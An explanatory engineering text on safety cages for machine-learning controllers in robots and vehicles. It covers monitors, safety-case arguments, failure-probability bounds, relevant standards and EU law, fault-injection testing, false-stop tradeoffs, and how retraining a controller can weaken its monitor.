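A vehicle can also run several perception systems and compare their results. Suppose three systems each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority misses about three pedestrians in a million. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to all three, perhaps because of low sun, the majority misses at least 100 in a million. Systems with different designs, training data and sensors are less likely to fail together, although each added system increases the computing load.

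Safety also depends on the voting rule. If one system detects a child and the other two detect an empty road, a majority vote lets the car drive on. A checker that stops the car whenever any system reports an obstacle would stop for the child, but it would also stop for a false report from any of the three.

Voting cannot help with objects that none of the systems has learned to recognise. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Cityscapes, a common set of street scenes with no category for dogs. Three networks with the same gap could all give the same wrong answer.

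The connected dependability cage therefore adds an anomaly monitor to the vote. One monitor compares several different AI perception systems, while the other tries to detect objects that the training data may not have included. If the disagreement is serious, the vehicle reduces its functions in stages and, if necessary, carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording, which gives the developers examples of situations their systems handle badly. Tests of both monitors on real vehicles show that the design is practical, but a safety claim would also need the rate at which both monitors miss the same danger, which may change with the streets and the weather.

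An alarm about the perception system helps only if the vehicle can respond without that system. Ferreira and colleagues find that most research covers how to raise the alarm but not how to respond to it. The usual responses are to hand control to a person, who may take too long to react, or to brake hard wherever the vehicle is. The stored stopping path from the previous section is a better response because the vehicle planned it before the alarm. But if the alarm comes one second late at 15 m/s, the vehicle has already driven 15 m on bad data, and its latest stored path may depend on that data. The vehicle should therefore also keep a path older than the detector's longest likely delay, and make sure it can still follow that path.

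## Making the safety case without testing every component

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated job in a stated place. The builder writes it for a skeptical reader, such as a regulator or an independent assessor. When a robot has a learned controller, the builder has little convincing evidence about the component that makes most of the decisions. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, acknowledges that AI development methods differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers cannot readily show compliance and will need "alternative safety arguments". A safety cage makes such an argument possible because most of the evidence can then be about simpler parts.

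A hospital might use a robot to carry linen, with a neural network driving it at walking pace. A checker with its own laser scanner compares the clear distance ahead with the distance the robot needs to stop. If the checker cuts the power, springs close the brakes. The worst hazard on the builder's list is that the robot knocks over a frail patient.

### An argument in five claims

1. **The envelope excludes the listed hazards.** While the robot stays inside the envelope, it cannot run into a person at a harmful speed.
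2. **The checker enforces the envelope.** No command reaches the motors if it would take the robot outside.
3. **The fallback works from every permitted state.** Wherever the checker lets the robot go, the brakes can still bring it to a safe state.
4. **Nothing disables the checker or the fallback together with the learned controller.** The event that makes the network dangerous leaves the other two working.
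5. **Therefore, the learned controller's faults cost availability, not safety.** Whatever the network commands, the worst result is a stationary robot and late linen.

The conclusion follows logically from the other four claims, so it needs no evidence of its own. An assessor who rejects it has to say which of the four is false or poorly supported.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What would defeat it |
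|---|---|---|
| The envelope excludes the hazards | Hazard analysis, accident records, the stopping calculation and its assumptions | A hazard that nobody listed |
| The checker enforces the envelope | Proof that the code applies the rule, inspection of the wiring, tests with forbidden commands | A second route from the network to the motors |
| The fallback works from every permitted state | Reachability analysis or proof, brake tests with the heaviest load, failure data for the brakes | A freshly mopped floor with less grip than the builder assumed |
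| Nothing disables them together | Inspection of everything the parts share, failure data for power and clocks, tests with injected faults | One fuse that supplies both the scanner and the brake release |

The safety case needs several kinds of evidence because each covers different faults. A proof about the checker's code can address programming errors but not worn brake pads, which need evidence such as ten years of brake records. The builder has to combine all the evidence in one argument, and there is no settled method for doing this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists combining evidence among the field's open research problems.

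The claim about the envelope is the easiest to get wrong without noticing, because a checker can work perfectly and still check the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an American Airlines flight in 1997 whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor raised its alarm, the electronics reset, and the pilots' displays went blank for a while. The monitor had done what its designers specified, so a proof of its code would not have prevented the failure.

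In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that managed the fuel was issuing correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, perhaps to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight. They recommend taking the checker's rules from the safety case itself, not from the software requirements of the component it watches. For the linen robot, the checker should test whether the clear distance exceeds the stopping distance. Checking whether the network delivers a path ten times a second may also be useful, but it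 would not detect a dangerous path that arrived on time.

### The parts that still need high integrity

The argument takes the network off the list of trusted parts, along with the route planner and the software that schedules deliveries. The list that remains is longer than the phrase "a simple checker" suggests:

- **Sensors:** a scanner with a scratched window may report a clear corridor.
- **Brakes:** they have to hold the heaviest load on the steepest ramp after years of wear.
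- **Power:** brakes that need electricity to close are useless in a power failure. Spring-loaded brakes avoid this, but a short circuit that keeps their release energised would hold them open.
- **Clocks:** if the checker's clock freezes, an old scan looks fresh and a late command looks punctual.
- **The selector:** a relay whose contacts have welded together keeps the motors running after the checker has tripped.
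- **The isolation:** if the network and the checker share a computer, whatever separates them needs the same integrity level as the checker.
- **The assumptions about the world:** these include the grip of the floor, the speed of people and the shape of obstacles. A scanner mounted at ankle height cannot detect a bed that overhangs its wheels.

The assumptions have no part numbers and don't appear on wiring diagrams, so a builder can easily leave them out. Each one needs a person responsible for it, a measurement to check it, and a planned response if it turns out to be false.

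Separating the trusted parts from the rest still brings a large benefit. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) give the example of the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada, where the safety systems contained tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system contained hundreds of thousands. They argue that the work of verifying software tends to grow exponentially with its size, so a tenfold reduction can make rigorous mathematical verification feasible.

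The Darlington nuclear plant had two safety systems, and Canadian rules required them to be completely separate from the control system and as separate as possible from each other. Wassyng and colleagues distinguish this from the ordinary practice of dividing a program into modules. Each module is simple, but much of the complexity moves into the connections between modules, which also have to be verified. A robot cannot fully copy Darlington's separation because the checker has to read the network's commands and act on the same wheels, so the safety case has to cover the connection between the checker and the network. Wassyng and colleagues also report that the pressure to relax the separation comes from manufacturers, not regulators. A robot builder can expect similar pressure because a second scanner costs money.

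### How many unsafe commands the checker may miss

Littlewood and Rushby explain one way to derive the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically, each of the hundred failures must be rarer than 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

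The same reasoning gives a target for the hospital robot. A thousand robots working 5,000 hours a year for ten years accumulate 50 million hours. With ten hazards on the list, each may occur at most 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> times per hour, close to the aviation figure. If the builder sells only ten robots, the target is a hundred times looser, so a safety case made for a small fleet may not be sufficient for a larger one.

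Suppose the network proposes something unsafe once in 100 hours, and the target is 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. If the checker misses a fraction *m* of the unsafe commands, then

10<sup>−2</sup> × *m* ≤ 10<sup>−9</sup>, so *m* ≤ 10<sup>−7</sup>

The checker may miss at most one unsafe command in ten million. To demonstrate this by testing alone, the builder would send the checker independent unsafe commands, or challenges, and count the misses. By the earlier formula for crash-free miles, 95% confidence requires 3.0/*m* challenges without a miss, where *m* is the allowed miss rate. That comes to 30 million challenges. The network would take three billion hours to produce that many in normal service, so testing the checker only that way runs into the billion-hour problem again.

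A simulator running ten challenges a second would finish thirty million in five weeks, but they would probably not be independent. That many variations on a person stepping out of a doorway exercise the same few lines of code, and none tests a glass door. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing credible down to a failure probability of about 10<sup>−4</sup>, and only if the tester draws the cases with the same probabilities as in real use and can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. Reaching that level takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The checker's failure probability has to be a thousand times lower, and the evidence for that further reduction must come largely from proof and the checker's simplicity.

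### Arguing that the checker has no dangerous faults

Littlewood and Rushby show how to include such evidence in the calculation. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where two protection systems could each shut down the reactor. One consisted of about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other was a much simpler hard-wired system.

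The failure rates of the two systems cannot be multiplied to find how often both fail, because some demands are harder than others. A demand that makes one system fail is more likely than average to make the other fail, even if separate teams built them. If each system failed once in 1,000 demands, they would fail together more often than once in a million. Experiments with independently written programs have confirmed that their failures are not independent.

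The way round this is to make a different kind of claim about the simple system. Instead of estimating how often it fails, the assessor estimates the probability that it contains any fault at all that could cause a dangerous failure. Littlewood and Rushby call a system with no such fault "perfect". It may still have bugs, as long as none of them is dangerous. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the complex system fails on a demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the simple one is imperfect, then

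probability that both fail ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

The two probabilities can be multiplied because a failure of the complex system does not make a fault in the simple one more likely. The simple system either contains a fault or does not, and this does not change from one demand to the next. The bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if a simple system with any dangerous fault failed every time the complex one did.

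For a complex controller with a checker, the corresponding formula is

rate of undetected unsafe behaviour ≤ *M* + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>

*F*<sub>A</sub> is the rate at which the controller does something unsafe, *P*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the checker is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share.

Littlewood and Rushby regard values of *P*<sub>B</sub> between 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup> as credible for thoroughly verified software. Even a machine-checked proof leaves some doubt about the specification, the proof tool and the parts that the proof left out. With the lowest of these values and no shared failures, the linen robot's rate is 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−4</sup> = 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour, a thousand times the target, so the safety case cannot rest only on a proof that the checker is correct.

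The builder can close the gap by adding tests to the proof. If an imperfect checker misses only one in 1,000 unsafe commands, the overall miss rate is 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−7</sup>, which exactly meets the target. Supporting that one-in-1,000 rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 challenges without a miss, instead of 30 million. The challenges still have to resemble the unsafe commands that the network will produce in use.

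A better network also helps. If it proposed something unsafe only once in 100,000 hours, the pessimistic bound would meet the target without the extra tests. To support that rate, the builder would need about 300,000 hours without an unsafe proposal, which a hundred robots could accumulate in seven months. So the network's quality matters to safety, although far weaker evidence about it is enough. The claim that its faults affect availability but not safety is strictly true only if the other four parts of the argument are certain to hold.

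These figures look more precise than they are. The probability of imperfection is a judgement, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assessing it. They quote a rule for combining such judgements: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident in one figure and 90% confident in the other, they can be only 85% confident in the product. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a simple system that is merely "quasi-perfect", in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

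This argument doesn't work for a checker that contains a neural network. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe that failures of learned models are so easy to find that no one can suppose a perfect model exists for a real task. They treat a network's error rate, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in use, as its probability of failure on demand. If the checker relies on a network to detect people, the builder has two failure rates and cannot justify multiplying them. This is a strong reason to prefer the geometric detectors and certificates of the previous section, despite their false stops.

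### Conditions that blind the checker

Suppose that 1% of the network's unsafe commands arise from a condition that also blinds the checker. A glass door across a corridor might do this if the network's camera and the checker's laser both look straight through it. The robot then carries out unsafe commands at a rate of at least

10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour

however good the checker is otherwise. This is 100,000 times the target. A hundred robots working 5,000 hours a year would carry out about fifty unsafe commands a year between them. A flawless proof of the checker's code would not change that figure at all.

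| Share of unsafe commands that coincide with a blind checker | Unsafe commands carried out, per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 1 in 10 million | 10<sup>−9</sup> |

The last row uses up the whole target, leaving nothing for any other failure. It is hard to imagine evidence that would support it for a robot in a busy building. According to Littlewood and Rushby, guidance for Britain's civil nuclear industry recommends claiming a probability of common-cause failure no lower than 10<sup>−5</sup>. If an assessor applied that limit to each unsafe command, the lowest rate that could be claimed for the linen robot would be 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. That matches the figure Koopman and Wagner give as a typical limit for fatal single-vehicle crashes, but it is a hundred times higher than the aviation target.

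Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about monitored systems. They argue that the controller and its checker do such different jobs that they would fail together mainly through shared sensors and mechanisms, and that good design can make such failures rare. This is plausible for an aircraft's fuel tanks but less convincing for a robot among people, because the scene itself is often hard to sense. Fog, glare and glass can defeat two sensors that share no components.

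The builder therefore has to look for shared causes of failure. One practical way is to list everything that the network, the checker and the fallback have in common, and to ask what happens when each item fails or is wrong. The battery, the connectors and the clock are obvious items. It is easier to forget a bracket that holds both sensors, a duct in which a passing trolley could crush both cables, a software library, a map, or the temperature inside the casing. The requirements document belongs on the list too. If the same engineer misread the robot's braking distance for both the planner and the checker, the checker will not detect the planner's error.

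For each item, the builder can separate the parts, add a different kind of sensor or remove the condition. For example, an ultrasonic sensor detects glass, and the laser can detect a glass door if the hospital sticks an opaque strip across it at the height of the beam. The strip may be the cheapest safety measure in the whole project, but the safety case then depends on it staying in place, so somebody has to inspect it.

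Dormant faults belong in the same calculation, since a scanner that failed last week is blind to today's unsafe command whatever caused it.

### False stops belong in the case too

False stops are a risk that the checker itself adds. Littlewood and Rushby count both kinds of failure, each weighted by its cost:

risk per hour ≤ *c*<sub>1</sub> × (rate of missed dangers) + *c*<sub>2</sub> × (rate of false stops)

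They warn that if false alarms have serious consequences, the safety case must make a stronger claim that the checker won't raise them than that it won't miss dangers. The checker can miss a danger only when the controller does something unsafe, but it can raise a false alarm by itself. In their example, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checker has a fault that makes it miss dangers is low enough to be useful. The chance of a fault that makes it raise false alarms may have to be 1 in 1,000,000, unless tests show that such alarms would be rare. The blank displays on the American Airlines flight show how serious the effects of a false alarm can be.

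Suppose the linen robot makes a false stop once in 1,000 hours, and one stop in 10,000 delays an emergency team long enough to cause a death. False stops alone would then cause 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour, a hundred times the target. They therefore affect safety as well as availability, since they can block a resuscitation team as well as delay linen. The builder can add a way for staff to push the stopped robot aside, or keep it out of the corridors that emergency teams use. Either measure would probably reduce this risk more cheaply than a better checker.

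### What standards accept

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, has a rule that suits this kind of design. It grades safety requirements from A to D (the most demanding) and lets a builder split one requirement between two redundant elements, which is called decomposition. A grade D requirement can be split into a C and an A, two Bs, or a D and a QM, which stands for ordinary quality management and carries no safety grade. In a safety cage, the D requirement is assigned to the checker and its fallback, and the QM requirement to the learned controller.

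The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent and each can meet the original requirement by itself. The builder has to analyse both failures with a common cause and cascading failures, in which a fault in one element spreads to the other. The lower grade is not justified if a shared cause remains without adequate protection. Decomposition also leaves the targets for random hardware failures unchanged, so adding a second cheap sensor does not by itself make the hardware acceptable.

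ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a laser scanner whose beam passes through glass is working as designed. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by a system's performance limits or an incomplete specification. A car with a safety cage needs evidence under both standards.

In aviation, the guidelines that Littlewood and Rushby cite allowed a system of the highest grade, Level A, to combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. This is less lenient than the split between D and QM, because Level C still requires a disciplined development process that is hard to apply to a neural network. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, is closer to the safety cage. It places a complex function that the builder cannot fully assure behind a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and requires the strictest assurance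 only for those added parts. Following the practice does not certify an aircraft, because the aviation authority still has to accept its use for that design.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, find that guidance for aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power follows the same pattern, with the learned component operating behind an independently designed monitor. They work for a company that sells a system built this way, so they have a commercial interest in this finding. They concede that their sources include research papers, proposed rules and a standard still in development. These do not amount to one certification regime, so a builder cannot take a certificate from one industry to another.

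Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that is organised around the safety case. It lists the topics the case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a safety cage or a numerical target. The five claims would fit into such a case, and the assessor would judge each on its evidence.

United Nations vehicle rules take a similar approach. Regulation 157, for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires the car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The UN's wider work on automated driving combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety case and safety management with track tests, road tests and reporting on vehicles in service. A safety cage counts as part of the manufacturer's safety case, but the complete vehicle must still be tested.

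### What European machinery law requires

The hospital robot falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which mentions machine learning directly. The regulation applies to machinery from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes aircraft and most road vehicles and tractors, which have their own rules.

The regulation covers machine learning mainly where it performs a *safety function*, meaning a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Part A of Annex I, the list of high-risk products, includes safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an outside body must assess everything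 in Part A. For a machine with a built-in learning system, this requirement applies only to that system.

A safety cage can therefore keep the driving network out of Part A, because the network performs no safety function if a conventional checker enforces the limits. But if the safety case relies on the network to slow down near patients, then slowing down is a safety function and the network is back in Part A. The rover that Nesti and colleagues built would have had this problem, since the zones at its sides were large enough only if the network kept to its own speed limit. A checker that uses a trained network to recognise people also belongs in Part A. Conventional logic units for safety functions, and devices that detect people, are in Part B when sold as separate products, and different assessment procedures apply to them.

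Lawyers and engineers can disagree about what "self-evolving" covers, because the regulation's list of definitions does not include it. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads it as covering any trained model, even one that stopped learning before use. On this reading, most machine-learning safety components need the stricter assessment. Intertek may gain business from that conclusion. The regulation's wording gives some support to a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise over a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests changes after the sale. A builder with a frozen network in a safety function should settle the question with an assessment body before fixing the design.

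Several of the regulation's technical requirements read like a description of a safety cage:

- Faults and errors in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations.
- A self-evolving machine must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- The loss of power or of a communication link must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping.
- Where software makes safety decisions in a self-evolving machine, the machine must be able to record data on them, and the data must remain available for a year.

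The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. An envelope that expands as the checker measures the robot's braking, like the one Feng and colleagues proposed for trains, changes a setting while the machine runs. The requirement does not forbid this outright, but the builder would have to show that no expansion the checker can make is hazardous. A fixed envelope is much easier to justify for a machine whose grip can change from one floor to the next.

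### Extending the idea to any AI system

Some researchers want to place a certified gatekeeper around AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, relative to the model. The proof is only as reliable as the model. The linen robot's model needs little more than distances, speeds and the grip of the floor, yet a glass door can still make it wrong. A model for an AI that designs drugs would have to describe the human body. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post, defends a narrower version, in which simple, proven code confines an untrusted driving AI to rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The post acknowledges that the guarantee then depends on working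 sensors and on other people obeying the law. It also suggests avoiding the largest world models by specifying responsible conduct instead of outcomes. For example, an AI would have to refuse material help with a biological attack, much as the law already requires of people. This makes the model smaller, but somebody still has to define "material help" precisely enough for a simple checker to recognise it.

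## Testing the cage and keeping it valid after retraining

A safety case needs tests as well as proofs. A builder can test a cage far more thoroughly than they can test a learned controller, because the cage has only a few limits and responses. But the tests have to include broken parts and nonsensical data, which rarely turn up during ordinary driving.

### Six tests, in order

The cheapest tests come first, so that they remove most of the errors before a heavy machine has to stop from full speed.

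1. Test each limit at its edge. The vehicle in the earlier example needs 27.1 m of clear road before it may accelerate, so the checker should permit the command at 27.2 m and block it at 27.0 m. Repeat this in every mode, including reverse.
2. Delay the data. Hold back a command, send an old laser scan again, and set the clock back by a second. The fallback should take over within the delay that the envelope allows for.
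3. Send invalid values, such as an infinite distance or a list of obstacles whose stated length is wrong.
4. Disconnect each sensor, processor and power supply in turn while the robot is moving. Then disconnect together any that a single event could disable.
5. Hand over from the worst permitted states: top speed, the heaviest load, the steepest slope, the middle of the sharpest turn.
6. Stop the real machine. Measure the distance from the moment the fault occurs, not from the moment the brakes close.

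The last test can itself hurt someone. NASA and the US Air Force had this problem with the F-16's automatic ground-collision system (described in the section on overriding), because testing it meant flying at mountains. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a set of slides by Skoog, the NASA project manager, explains the method. The team measured the reserve, which is the number of seconds the recovery could be delayed before the aircraft would hit the ground. They simulated every run first and began flying with a reserve of at least four seconds. For the runs that imitated accidents, they then reduced it to three, two and at least 1.5 seconds, and stopped sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. Staff in a control room watched the altitude, speed and dive angle, and could call off the run.

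A robot builder can copy this with a foam block. The builder first places the block well beyond where the robot should stop, then moves it closer only while the measured stopping distances match the calculated ones.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, the tester causes a fault on purpose and observes whether the robot stays safe. Examples include delaying data, sending invalid values and cutting the power.

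*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, describes five years of this work at Carnegie Mellon University. The team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned aircraft. Their tool, ASTAA, intercepts the messages between a robot's components and changes some of them. A test might replace one joint angle with infinity for a few seconds and leave everything else alone. Because the other messages still arrive, the robot starts up normally and its feedback loops keep running. Of the 133 bugs the team could classify this way, 74 appeared only when normal messages came before or after the bad one, so sending a single bad value to an idle component would have missed them.

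The tool also needs a way to recognise a failure. Crashes and frozen programs, which are easy to detect, revealed about 69% of the bugs. But many of the robots had no written safety rules, so the tool could check for little else. On one robot that had such rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or freeze. A safety cage's envelope already supplies these rules.

Some of the bugs were in the kind of check that a safety cage depends on. One vehicle's speed limit failed in reverse, because the software compared the limit with a negative speed. On another robot, the measured speed became "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer produces for a calculation with no valid answer, such as zero divided by zero. Asking whether NaN is greater than the limit always gives the answer "false". The software therefore never found the robot to be over the limit, and the robot kept accelerating.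 Reversing the question fixes this:

```
if speed > limit: stop            # NaN never stops the robot
if not (speed <= limit): stop     # NaN always stops the robot
```

Some compilers have an option that makes programs faster by assuming NaN never occurs, and this option may turn the second line back into the first. The builder should therefore run this test on the compiled program the robot will use.

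Koopman and Wagner write in their slides that the same project found clocks that ran backwards or jumped, and software that accepted stale data. They report that fault injection commonly finds defects that extensive field testing has missed. *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a later set of slides (Koopman, 2018), describes how an infinite joint angle makes a robot's arm windmill dangerously. Hutchison and colleagues mention a more expensive failure, the 2016 crash of the ExoMars lander, which probably happened because its software did not allow for timing differences between sensors. The lander behaved as if it had landed while it was still kilometres above Mars.

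Most of these bugs were easy to trigger. Sending one bad value in one field, once, was enough for 42% of them. Most would also have been easy to prevent. Rejecting impossible values would have stopped 58 bugs. Checking that related values agree, such as an image's size and its height and width, would have stopped another 40, and only the remaining 14 needed something else.

Hutchison and colleagues tested mainly prototypes and did not compare their tool with other methods, so their figures are weak evidence of how common such bugs are in finished products. They also usually left timestamps unchanged, because a robot would reject a message with an altered timestamp and the test would find no deeper bugs. The builder of a checker needs to confirm that it rejects such messages, so its tests should include altered timestamps.

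A failure can matter even when the input that causes it looks absurd. One group of developers ignored a report that a bad value could drive a robot's arm into its own base, calling the input implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the bug by accident and seriously damaged an expensive tool on the end of the arm.

### Missed dangers and false stops

Once the cage responds correctly to faults, the builder has to measure how often it misses a danger and how often it stops the robot when there is none. Adjusting a threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other.

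Suppose a warehouse robot needs 1.0 m to stop and often works 1.3 m from a shelf. Its distance sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Ten times a second, the checker compares the measured distance with a threshold and stops the robot if the distance is below it.

| Threshold | Chance of missing an obstacle at 1.0 m, per check | Chance of a false alarm at 1.3 m, per check | Average time between false alarms near the shelf |
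|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 m | 2.3% | 0.003% | 53 minutes |
| 1.15 m | 0.13% | 0.13% | 74 seconds |
| 1.20 m | 0.003% | 2.3% | 4 seconds |

None of these thresholds is good enough. Requiring two low readings in a row at 1.15 m would increase the time between false stops to about 15 hours, but it would roughly double the chance of a miss and add a tenth of a second to every genuine stop. A better sensor reduces both errors. If the standard deviation falls to 2.5 cm, the chance of each error at 1.15 m is about one in a billion per check, or one false stop in roughly three years.

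Real errors can persist. A shiny shelf, for example, can produce the same wrong reading for minutes. The builder should therefore measure both rates on recorded data, and measure misses separately for each kind of danger. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a perception monitor against every threat identified in the safety analysis, since it may detect some much better than others.

Even a very low false-alarm rate produces many stops, because the checker runs so often. At ten checks a second, one false alarm per million checks stops a robot about every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such robots has about 36 false stops an hour.

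If each robot works 5,000 hours a year and meets one real danger in that time, its operators see about 180 false stops for every genuine one. They learn that a stop is almost always false, so widening a limit or covering a sensor seems harmless to them. Nothing corrects that impression until a real danger occurs.

The best-documented example of designers taking this problem seriously is Auto-GCAS, an F-16 collision avoidance system that pilots can switch off. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The study did not count how often anyone switched it off.

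The designers wanted the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, they had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment that felt comfortable. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that moment and the point at which the aircraft can no longer clear the ground. A recovery that begins within this time avoids the ground without annoying the pilot. A builder of delivery robots could measure how late experienced human drivers brake for the obstacles the robots face, and check whether the cage can wait that long before intervening.

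The flight tests measured both kinds of error. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that the final flight checked that the aircraft could fly low among peaks and canyons without unwarranted recoveries, and replayed typical F-16 accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the test programme included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. An experimental F-16 had already made more than 2,500 during 22 years of development.

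Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's page, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, but a save is a fairly concrete event, so these counts are strong evidence that a simple override can work for years in service. They do not give either error rate, because that would require knowing how many crashes the system failed to prevent and how many recoveries were needless. The hazard is also unusually easy to bound, because mountains do not move and the aircraft carries a map of them.

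Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively. The system would then face different emergencies from those in its tests, even though its software was the same. Retraining a learned controller can also change the emergencies its safety cage has to handle.

### How a better controller can make the robot less safe

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this at the University of Florence and City, University of London. In the CARLA simulator, a neural network learned by trial and error to drive a car, turning sensor data directly into commands. The team saved five versions of the network, C1 to C5, at successive stages of training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used conventional software and a separate lidar to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead,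 and braked when the car came too close to one.

Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The team recorded the network's commands and replayed each trip with the monitor attached. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, and the team counted any earlier alert as a false alarm.

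Replaying the trips tested the monitor on exactly the crashes the network would have caused. If the monitor could have braked at any point, a false alarm early in the trip might have delayed the car and avoided the crash by luck. But replaying also prevented the monitor from causing crashes, for instance by braking in front of another car.

The most informative comparison is between C2 and C5, the two versions that crashed least without the monitor. Each cell below gives the figure for C2 first, then the figure for C5.

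| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when driving alone but 18% more often with the monitor attached. Averaged over all traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor was 0.154 per kilometre for C2 and 0.174 for C5. A builder who measured the monitor on C2 and assumed it would work as well on C5 would have predicted a rate of 0.107 for C5, which is 39% too low.

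The monitor still made every version safer, and with it C5 crashed less than C1. False alarms occurred in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average, which is too often for passengers to tolerate.

A simpler case with invented numbers shows how the reversal happens. Suppose the hospital's linen robot has a checker that misses half of all glass doors and catches every other danger. Over 100,000 hours, the original network makes 1,000 unsafe proposals, and two of them involve glass. Retraining cuts the total to 100, but the network also learns a shortcut through a corridor with glass doors, so four of the 100 involve glass.

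| | Unsafe proposals per hour | Share missed | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 0.1% | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| After retraining | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 2% | 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |

The network is ten times safer by itself, yet the robot has twice as many accidents.

Accidents increase only if the new network gets into dangerous situations that the old one avoided. A rise in the share missed is not enough. If retraining had removed 900 proposals that the checker would have caught and changed nothing else, the share missed would have risen from 0.1% to 1%, but the number of accidents would have stayed the same. In the City study, crashes that the monitor failed to prevent became more frequent at all four traffic levels, so C5 must have crashed in new ways. The increase in normal traffic was only 4% and could be chance, since the paper gives no margins of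 error. The share prevented fell sharply at all four levels.

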